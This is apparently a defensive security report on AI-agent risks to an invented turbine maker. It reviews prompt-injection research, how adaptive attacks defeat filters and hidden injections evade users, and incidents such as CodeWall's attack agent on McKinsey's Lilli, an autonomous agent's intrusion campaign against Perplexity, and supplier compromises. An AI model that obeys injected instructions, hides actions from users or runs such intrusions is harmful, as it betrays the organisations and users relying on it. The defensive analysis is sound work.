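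A targeted attacker can also rehearse. Varnholt bought its mail assistant from a cloud provider, so an attacker can buy the same product, fill a test mailbox with made-up turbine correspondence, and refine an injection there. The failed attempts don't appear in Varnholt's logs, so Varnholt loses much of the early warning that David C hoped to get from failed tool calls. The procurement agent is harder to copy because a small firm built it.

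Rehearsing on a different model works less well. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15 to 50% of the attacks in an earlier red-teaming competition, where people attack a system to test it, also worked on other models. More attacks should carry over between two installations of the same product because the model is identical, but the rehearsal copy lacks Varnholt's own instructions and permissions.

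If the injection works, the attacker can do whatever the agent identity has permission to do, usually for the length of one task, and the user may never notice. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) distinguishes injections that show up in the agent's final answer from those that leave no trace there. The difference depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. The researchers built an attack that uses a single tool result to make the agent do both, and on four models it produced more hidden successes than the other attacks they tried. Their tests covered only one exchange, so a user who kept working with the agent might still have noticed something later. Even so, a Varnholt buyer who receives a sensible draft can't conclude that the agent did nothing else.

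### How often injections succeed

For some years the developers of defences mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, and many reported success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 of these defences and attacked them adaptively. Their programs proposed candidate texts, scored how well each one did, and used the scores to write better ones. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online competition. Most of the defences fell to over 90% of the adaptive attacks. (Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from misusing a model, a related problem.)

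Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. Two of these defences work through the prompt. One marks text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

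These conditions favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see how confident the filter was. An outsider writing to Varnholt sees much less. The results are therefore poor estimates of how often a real attack would work, but they are good evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks does little to show that a defence is secure.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt generally had to cause a specific harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final answer. The actions resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an agent was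 sorting mail, and the injection made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker with a rehearsal copy and good knowledge of Varnholt's purchasing would be closer to those conditions than most attackers.

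The newest independent figures also come from Gray Swan. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that in the firm's December tracker, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models came close behind, while Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Today, a company's choice of model probably matters more than any filter it could add.

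The same model can also resist attacks much better in one job than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Varnholt therefore can't apply one number from a model's documentation to all three of its agents.

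Browser agents have improved a lot since then. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on its successor in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it comes from the developer's own attacker. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all browser tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on that attacker's success rate would be about 2.3%, and a better attacker could succeed more often.

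Other developers have published less. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 contained one figure on prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors. Nasr and colleagues had shown six months earlier that fixed tests of this kind are misleading.

### What repeated tries add

The formula for at least one success in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, assumes that the attempts are independent. Published results can show how far real attempts depart from independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong attacks after one, ten and 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for one and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

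| Model and test | One try | Several tries, measured | Several tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 | 38% at 10; 99% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | nearly 100% at 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% at 15 |
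| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% at 15 |

The formula gives too high a figure every time. The likely reason is that a single-try rate is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Take an invented set of 100 companies, of which 90 are immune to an attack and ten succumb to each try with a probability of 10%. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63 of them will fall within 100 tries. In fact almost all of the ten vulnerable companies fall and none of the others do, which makes about ten. In general, if $p_i$ is the chance in scenario $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ scenarios, then

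$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k .$$

Attackers also repeat themselves, so three hundred attempts may include only a handful of different ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies in new ways. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other failed in 11. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. The sample is small, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

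An attacker who learns from earlier attempts pushes the error the other way, as the adaptive attacks on the two prompt defences showed. A targeted attacker can also choose the scenario, for instance by ignoring the mail assistant and attacking whichever agent is easiest to compromise. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout their competition, so the participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient. But participants could switch between models and scenarios, so we can infer little from this result about one attacker who repeatedly tries the same target.

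Varnholt can use the formula as a planning ceiling for an attacker who is no better than the benchmark's and doesn't improve. At a 0.2% success rate per attempt, an attacker who tries one injection every working day for a year (250 attempts) has at most about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The company shouldn't rely on that ceiling against a group that rehearses its attacks.

### Why filters wear out

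A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters with an adaptive search, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. Combining several filters didn't stop it. A filter is also a neural network, so an attacker can search for text that gets past it and still steers the main model.

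Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, such as a company rule requiring one extra step before the user's task can go ahead. Varnholt's suppliers send genuine messages of this kind every day. If the purchasing mailbox received 300 genuine messages a day (an invented figure) and a stricter filter blocked 2% of them, six suppliers a day would get no answer, and somebody in purchasing would soon ask for a looser setting.

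Filters are still worth having because they are easy to install and, as Nasr and colleagues accept, block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. But they mostly just add initial work for an attacker who can test attacks in advance, because a text that passes the filter once may keep passing until somebody updates it.

### Separating untrusted text from authority

A sturdier approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong author, and to design the software to reduce the harm. Suppose Varnholt's buyer again asks for a supplier's quotation to be compared with last year's price. One model receives only the buyer's request and writes the whole plan: find the message, extract the price, compare it, and save a draft. A second model, which has no tools, reads the supplier's letter and may return only a number. Ordinary code carries out the plan. An instruction hidden in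 the letter can therefore make the number wrong but can't add a step to the plan.

The plan alone doesn't control where data goes, so the software can also label each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Anything derived from the data keeps these labels. Before each action, the code checks the labels against a rule, for instance that text from outside the company must never determine the recipient of a message. Computer scientists call this *information-flow control*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* names FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses it to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, which means that it applies fixed rules and doesn't need a model to recognise the attack. Rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker, because the code checks only the labels.

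Some tasks no longer work as a result. The agent can still handle the quotation request, because the buyer specified every step, but not "Deal with whatever came in this morning", because the messages have to determine what happens next. The coding agent has the same difficulty whenever an engineer asks it to fix the problem described in a ticket that someone else wrote. Varnholt could leave such tasks to people, or have a person approve the actions the agent proposes. Approval only helps if that person looks at the action itself, since the agent's description of it may leave out the injected part.

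A milder version trains the model to check, before every action, whether the action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that the researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH did this with a system called PIPETTE. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the retrained small models on AgentDojo. Attackers that rewrote their texts over around 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. Retraining didn't hurt ordinary work, and one model completed 64.95% of tasks that contained no attack, up from 61.86%. But the check still depends on the model's own judgement, so it can fail where a rule in code would hold. A company that buys its agents as finished products can't retrain them, though it can ask the vendor which of these designs the product uses.

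Even strict separation doesn't confirm that a supplier's price is correct. It also depends on the plan, the rules and the standing instructions being the ones the company wrote, and an intruder with access to the database behind the agent can change them.

### A service with an ordinary flaw: McKinsey

In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall ran its own attack agent against Lilli, the assistant the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and gained read and write access to the production database within two hours.

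The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them required no login. One of these stored users' search queries in a database. Its programmers had used parameterised queries to protect the search terms against SQL injection, but had inserted field names directly into the database command. The agent noticed that the database's error messages contained the field names it had sent. It varied its requests fifteen times, learning a little more about the command from each error, and then received live data.

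CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and 57,000 user accounts. It says the agent also found 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. Lilli had gathered consultants' questions about their clients in one place, whereas an intruder in McKinsey's mail system would have had to search thousands of separate mailboxes.

Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command and changed the answers given to tens of thousands of consultants. CodeWall says it did only verification, so its warnings about poisoned advice describe what an attacker could have done. It also claims that a changed instruction leaves no trace in any log, but a database can record every change if its owner turns on logging.

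CodeWall sells the tool and its article ends with an offer to customers, so its figures deserve some caution. Its account of the basic flaw is more credible. By CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey's security chief replied the day after the report, and the company closed the unprotected endpoints the same day. In The Stack, Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, called the flaws classic failures of application security that happened to reach an AI system, and regarded the writable instructions as the new part. Both points seem right, since an ordinary security test should have found the open endpoints, but a tester who had never thought about agents might have rated the table of instructions as harmless configuration.

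To use this route against Varnholt, an attacker would need to know which agent services are reachable from the internet and what software they run. The procurement agent looks most exposed, because a small firm runs it on its own servers. Prompt filters and approval rules written into the agent's instructions would not stop this attack. The route fails if every endpoint checks who is calling and what that caller may do, and if the account used to answer searches has no permission to change instructions.

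### The attempt on Perplexity

Those checks worked during an attack on Perplexity in the autumn. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), an autonomous agent spent two weeks looking for credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to several developers' models. The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing framework. NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026) reports that the operator wanted access to two frontier models for an unknown purpose.

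The agent tried *server-side request forgery*, a risk for any assistant that opens links. In this attack, the attacker gives a server a link to an internal address, and the server fetches it with its own access. In a cloud, one such address returns credentials. Perplexity's software blocked internal addresses, so the agent tried domain names that pointed to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later. Perplexity's chief executive, quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), said this failed because the software checks the address at the moment it connects, so the switch came too late. The agent's 3,681 guesses at file names in cloud storage also failed.

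The campaign was more persistent than most human intruders would be. Help Net Security reports that in one workspace a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later retried 19 of them. It used more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 proxy addresses so that no single account showed the whole pattern.

Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the attack on 2 November, when the attacker sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. The attacker had created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and begun probing at low volume, so this activity went unflagged for at least five days. A group trying to stay hidden would have skipped the burst of requests, and the checks would then have had to stop it without that alert.

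The account comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in showing that its controls worked. It draws on the company's own logs and on over 10,000 files that the attacker left open on a server. Perplexity warns that these files cover only part of the operation and that agents may overstate their success in their notes. The files led to two other companies, where the same agent got much further. At one, it logged into a management interface left open on a demonstration system, installed a program that ran its commands, and collected passwords and keys for 15 hours. The system held working credentials, although demonstration systems seldom appear on lists of critical assets.

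### Stolen and over-broad agent identities

At the other company, the agent found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository. Somebody had deleted the token from the current code, but nobody had revoked it. The attacker used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace and then obtained temporary Amazon credentials. Their narrow permissions didn't include Bedrock, so the attacker couldn't reach the goal despite controlling the workspace.

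An attacker with a stolen key doesn't have to persuade a model, which might not work. They need to know which system the key opens, but can usually find out by trying it. Attackers find leaked keys quickly. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes a test in which the security firm Permiso published one of its own Amazon keys in a code repository. Someone took it within minutes, and an illicit chat service used it to make more than 75,000 successful calls to models in two days. Permiso had turned on full logging, but none of the real victims it had studied had done so. By default, the logs left out prompts and answers, so those companies couldn't tell what the thieves had used their accounts for.

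That thief wanted free computing. A targeted attacker would use a key sparingly and for tasks the agent normally does. According to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, companies make this easier when they leave agents' keys unchanged for long periods, share one key among several agents, or store keys badly. Varnholt's coding agent uses one service account for all software teams. A thief who took the account's key from one team's build script could read every other team's repositories, including the machine programs. Cancelling the key would stop work in all the teams, which gives people a reason to wait until they are certain it has been stolen.

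An agent can also keep its access after the permission behind it has been withdrawn. The guidance describes systems that check an agent's rights only at startup and rely on that result afterwards. Suppose that Varnholt removes an engineer's access to the coating settings at noon, while the assistant still has a session open under her login. If the document store checked her rights only that morning, the assistant can read the settings until the session ends, and so can anyone who has taken over the session. Checking each request when it arrives prevents this, but it slows the system somewhat and needs a permission system that can respond quickly.

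An attacker does not need to steal anything if an agent has over-broad rights, because those rights turn the agent into a confused deputy. In an example from the guidance, a user outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Varnholt's procurement agent, which can spend €20,000 at a time, arguably already goes beyond that.

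Logs are poor evidence in all these cases. The resource-planning system records an order from the procurement agent's account in the same way whether a buyer asked for it, a hidden instruction caused it or a thief used the key. Software that looks for unusual behaviour has the same problem as long as the attacker stays within the agent's routine, which is very broad for an agent that works at night and handles hundreds of records an hour.

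Varnholt can recover some of the lost information by comparing two logs. The harness logs every task it starts and every tool call it makes, and the connected system logs every action it carries out. An order without a matching tool call in the harness's log points to a stolen key. After an injection the two logs match, so an investigator has to check the text the agent read before it placed the order. This is possible only if the harness keeps that text and the attacker can't reach where it is stored.

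## Entry through suppliers

Varnholt could lose its blade designs through another company's mistake even if it checked every caller, replaced every old key and read every log. Its agents depend on a cloud provider, a small software firm, a coding product, a model provider and the many strangers who publish packages in a public registry. A *supplier route* is entry to an organisation through a product, service, component or account of another company it relies on. An attacker who takes this route usually gets in with a valid key or through a routine update, so there is no obvious sign that the customer's systems should block the attack.

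### What an intruder at each supplier would hold

Varnholt can better judge the risk from a supplier by asking what an attacker would gain at Varnholt by taking it over, and how much of that Varnholt could notice or check. Companies tend to rank suppliers by how much they pay them, but this is a poor guide to the risk, because a free package that nobody at Varnholt has heard of can read whatever the build server can read.

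| Supplier | What an intruder there gains at the customer | What the customer can see | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of software libraries | Code that runs with the rights of the program or build server | Names, versions, often the source code | That a file matches the published one |
| Connected online services | Access tokens for mail, documents or customer records | The permissions it granted, and what the token did in its own systems | Little about how the supplier stores the token |
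| Makers of tools and skills for agents | Code on the agent's machine and text in the model's input | The files, or only a description if the tool runs elsewhere | Behaviour during a test |
| Publishers of downloadable models | Influence over the model's output; with some file formats, code that runs on loading | A very large file of numbers | That the file is the one the publisher released |
| Contractors | A login, often with administrator rights | Every login and action, if it keeps logs | Whether the contractor still needs the access |
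| The model provider | The text that agents send, and control over output that turns into actions | Its own requests, the answers and the bill | Almost nothing about the servers or the model |

Most of these checks establish where something came from. Varnholt could compute a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. But nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's billions of weights whether someone has trained a hidden behaviour into it.

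Customers also often don't know about flaws that others have already found. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in connector software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for linking assistants to other systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the firm made public, but many of the others, which it reported privately, were still unfixed in late November. Private reporting sensibly keeps the details from attackers, but it also prevents Varnholt from finding out whether its own connectors are affected.

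Contractors' access is the easiest to check, but companies still overlook it. InfoCity's *Кибератаки и сбои ноября затронули мировых IT-гигантов* (2026) relays the security company Barracuda's account of an intrusion on 1 and 2 November. The attackers used a former contractor's key that nobody had revoked. They reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours and left signs that they had used ARTEX. Varnholt's IT contractor has administrator rights over the whole network, so an old key of that kind would be more useful to an attacker there than any email carrying injected instructions.

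### Tokens held by a chat agent: Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells an AI chat agent called Drift, which many customers connect to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues Drift an *access token*, which a program presents in place of a password, and a *refresh token*, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out that whoever holds these tokens has lasting access without stealing a password or passing a multi-factor check.

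Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe what happened to customers in August 2025:

1. A group that Google calls UNC6395 obtained tokens that customers had granted to Drift. The report doesn't explain how.
2. From 8 August at the latest, the group used them to log into customers' Salesforce systems. It counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each, then exported large volumes of data.
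3. It searched the exported data for other secrets, such as Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake.
4. It deleted the export jobs it had created, but the logs survived.
5. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

A Google analyst said the group used a Python tool to automate the theft at each organisation, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. This helps explain how the theft could reach the more than 700 organisations that Google counted as potentially affected, a figure reported in The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025).

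Larsen and colleagues think the group mainly wanted credentials. Support cases are a good place to look, presumably because people paste in passwords and keys when they ask for help. A customer that only cancelled Drift's token would therefore have left the thieves with working keys to other systems.

Customers also had to rely on Salesloft to tell them whether they were affected, and the guidance changed. Salesloft first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. On 9 August the group had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

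The thieves' reach depended on each token's permissions. They could open only the mail accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, but in Salesforce the same supplier's tokens let them export whole categories of records.

Drift mattered because hundreds of companies had given its maker the credentials the chat agent needed to be useful. Nobody had to deceive the agent's model. Varnholt has made the same arrangement with the small firm that runs its procurement agent. An intruder on that firm's servers could read the purchasing mailbox and place orders of up to €20,000, however well the model resists prompt injection.

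### Code that runs during a build: Trivy and LiteLLM

Attackers can also get keys by compromising a software supplier, because the supplier's code runs where customers keep their keys. Trivy is a free scanner for known software flaws, and companies often run it automatically every time they build a program. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a company's programs send requests to several model providers through one interface, so it handles the keys for all of them. In late March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed to have compromised both, along with other projects.

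According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP got in through compromised packages in PyPI, the public registry for Python, and through malicious pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It then used its access to the projects' repositories to plant SANDCLOCK, a credential stealer that collected Amazon keys and GitHub tokens from the build environments where it ran. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups.

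Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, handled numerous cases connected with these compromises. Google names none of the victims and doesn't estimate how many installations led to a further break-in. It says the LiteLLM compromise could expose many companies' AI keys. It also warns that an intruder with access to a company's internal models could use them to find and collect sensitive data, but it cites no case of this from the campaign.

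InfoCity reports that from 10 November attackers used stolen developer accounts to insert code into installation scripts and automated builds on GitHub. The security firm Endor Labs found inserted code in more than 8,900 repositories and credential thefts in at least 1,806 of them, or about one in five, although some thefts probably went unnoticed. The attackers could undo their changes and delete the logs after the code had run, so a developer who checked the repository a day later might have found nothing wrong.

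If the coding agent at Varnholt installs a malicious package on the build server, the package could steal the key to the agent's shared service account, provided it can read that key. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model, because the agent might install a compromised package for an ordinary reason, such as an engineer asking it to update everything.

### Skills that contain both code and instructions

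A *skill* is a package that gives an agent a new ability. It typically contains instructions for the model on when and how to use it, and often code that performs the task. Skills combine the risk of a software library with the risk of injected text, because the user has chosen to install both in the agent.

In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported on security risks in skills for OpenClaw, an agent that users direct through instant messages. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers published packages that looked like ordinary skills but contained hidden routines, which could run commands on a user's machine once installed. Because OpenClaw has extensive access to the machine it runs on, a malicious skill could download more programs or find local data and send it out.

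Skills written without malicious intent can also be dangerous. A skill that handles passwords carelessly may expose them to injected instructions, other skills or ordinary malware. Checking for malicious intent won't reveal this problem.

OpenClaw and VirusTotal have since added automatic scanning to ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills. A tool called Code Insight analyses what each package does, and the marketplace then approves it, attaches a warning or blocks it. This is an improvement, because Deng and colleagues found that OpenClaw's core loaded plugins without strict integrity checks. But an attacker can keep revising a malicious skill until it passes. A skill can also fetch text or code from the internet after installation, which the scanner will not have examined.

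Google calls this route opportunistic by nature. An attacker targeting Varnholt would have to publish a skill and hope that an employee there installed it. They could improve their chances with a skill that only a turbine maker would want, such as one that converts a particular format of blade drawing.

### From a model host to an editor: Cursor

In October 2026 an attacker passed through two suppliers to reach software developers. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI assistants. Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, Cursor among them. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* give the steps from Cursor's incident report:

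1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. An attacker obtained that key from Fireworks.
2. The storage area held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on their data. Some contained passwords and keys in plain text.
3. With those credentials the attacker entered several online tools that Cursor used, and copied old code, some support data and credentials that users had once sent to the support team.
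4. Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials it had found. By then the attacker also had a credential that could publish to Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions.
5. On 29 October the attacker used it to distribute an altered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The altered versions were available for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It collected details about the machine and tried to open a permanent remote connection for the attacker. The connection failed on many machines because of programming errors and the need for administrator rights.

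The Fireworks key was read-only, so most companies would have rated it as low risk. The exposed session records belonged to less than 0.05% of Cursor's users, but they were dangerous because coding agents see whatever developers paste or open, including keys, and the transcripts had been kept for a year. Most of the 5,000 people who received the extension had probably never heard of Fireworks.

The same breach at Fireworks is linked to data thefts at the transport company Uber and the software company Notion, according to Network Security Magazine. Attackers can therefore target businesses through the data they share with the company that runs the models, even without tampering with the models.

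### Anthropic's sales and personnel software

Unlike those attackers, who each began with a supplier and then found its customers, the security start-up Cathedral began with a customer, Anthropic. It was testing Anthropic under a programme that pays outside researchers for finding security flaws. Inc. Russia relays the Washington Post's account, which is based on a report by Cathedral and on Anthropic's reply.

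Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then set AI agents to work on programs from other companies that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours, not counting the earlier days, the agents found flaws in those programs that gave them routes into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral informed Anthropic in early October and also told the vendors, whose names remain secret.

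Cathedral says that its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages about advanced models on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. According to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic didn't confirm Cathedral's list. The two accounts can both be true, since a personnel system would be expected to hold salaries.

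Anthropic says that the researchers did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and the reports of Cathedral's findings don't claim otherwise. The company found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It switched off the affected services and restored them only after the vendors confirmed their fixes.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells security services to the US government. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, the news came out hours after Anthropic published the filing for its stock-market listing.

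It is unclear how quickly Anthropic stopped the intrusion. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day", which could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) rightly notes that detecting an intruder isn't the same as stopping one. It also cites Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and said that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

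A vendor's weak security limits the safety only of what a company has connected to that vendor, and the company can change what it connects. If Anthropic's account is right, the weakest vendor determined how safe the salary records were, but the company had kept its code and models out of that vendor's reach. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with", which seems too strong.

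### Broad compromises and aimed ones

Attackers can compromise a supplier with many customers and then search among its customers for victims worth pursuing. They can also choose a victim first and attack a supplier only to reach that victim. Varnholt needs to consider both, because they call for somewhat different defences.

Most publicly reported supplier compromises have been broad. Google assessed the Drift thefts as opportunistic, TeamPCP passed its stolen credentials on to partners, and anyone might have installed the OpenClaw skills. A broad compromise can still lead to a targeted attack. Someone who holds records from 700 companies can search them for a particular name in an afternoon, and a partner who acquires stolen credentials may want something different from the thief. Varnholt could become a target because its data was stolen in a broad compromise.

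Cathedral chose its target first and then entered through a supplier, but it had the target's permission, so the case shows that the method works but is little evidence of how often hostile groups use it. The espionage group GTG-20006 used the same approach with hostile intent when it broke into hotel Wi-Fi companies, though that case did not involve agent systems. As far as investigators could tell, none of the hostile attacks on agent suppliers described here began with a single customer in mind.

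This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A broad compromise has hundreds of victims who might notice it, and somebody eventually publishes a warning. A supplier that loses one customer's token may never find out, and has little reason to announce the loss if it does.

Attacking one of a supplier's customers can differ little technically from attacking many, as an incident at Optimizely in November shows. Optimizely supplies code that its customers' websites load directly from its servers. InfoCity reports that attackers changed a field in which each customer stores its own script, placing malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC. With the same access, they could presumably have changed the field for just one customer, which would have left much less to notice for the researchers who found 188 altered scripts.

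Varnholt's procurement agent is the most plausible entry point for a targeted attack. The firm that runs it is small, has few customers and probably employs nobody to watch its servers at night. An attacker who has studied Varnholt would find this firm easier to breach than the cloud provider, and would get nearly the same access to purchasing.

### What the usual remedies would have stopped

Security advice on suppliers usually recommends five measures. An *inventory* lists every component, service and key that a company uses. A *signature* is a cryptographic mark that lets a customer check who released a file and whether it has changed since. *Pinning* means installing one exact version of a component, identified by its checksum, until somebody deliberately chooses another. Companies can also limit what tokens give access to and how long they last, and write security duties into contracts.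 The table applies these measures to the cases above, and its verdicts are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Inventory | Signature | Pinning | Limits on tokens | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No, but speeds up the clean-up | No | No | Narrow permissions would have reduced the loss | No |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | No, but shows which builds to check | Probably not | Yes, for versions pinned before the change | Would have reduced the loss | Usually none exists |
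| OpenClaw skills | No | No | No, if the skill was malicious from the start | Would have reduced the loss | No |
| Cursor's altered extension | No | Yes, if the editor had required Anthropic's signature | Yes | Yes, at Cursor | Perhaps, by limiting how long data is kept |
| Anthropic's business software | No | No | No | Might have kept the researchers out of some systems | Perhaps, by requiring tests |
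| The former contractor's key | Yes, if somebody acts on it | No | No | Yes, with an expiry date | Not by itself |

**Inventories** stop few attacks themselves, but every other response depends on them. When Google advised customers to replace every token connected to Drift, a company without a list first had to find out which systems it had connected and who had approved them. An inventory also shows which connections nobody uses. Suppose Varnholt has twelve connected suppliers, each with a 3% chance (an invented figure) of losing its keys in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Removing six unused connections cuts it to about 17% with almost no effort.

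**Signatures** would have helped in the Cursor case because the attacker replaced a file after its real author had finished with it. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attacker placed the altered copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace. Access to the cache doesn't give an attacker Anthropic's signing key, so an editor that required Anthropic's signature would have rejected the copies. At Trivy and LiteLLM, TeamPCP had access to the projects' own repositories, and a release process that signs whatever is in the repository would give malicious code a valid signature. The author of a malicious skill can also sign it. A signature proves where something came from, which is useful only if the right person still controls that source and is honest.

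**Pinning** keeps out a bad release until someone updates. The pin has to use the checksum, because a version label on GitHub can be moved to different code. Pinning can't help with a service that runs on the supplier's servers, because the customer never installs a version; Optimizely's customers, for example, loaded whatever its servers sent that day.

Sooner or later a company has to update, and a waiting period before each update lets other users discover problems first. The altered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, so a wait of one day would have avoided it. If the time until somebody discovers a malicious release follows an exponential distribution with an average of $\tau$ days, the chance that it is still undiscovered after a wait of $w$ days is

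$$e^{-w/\tau}.$$

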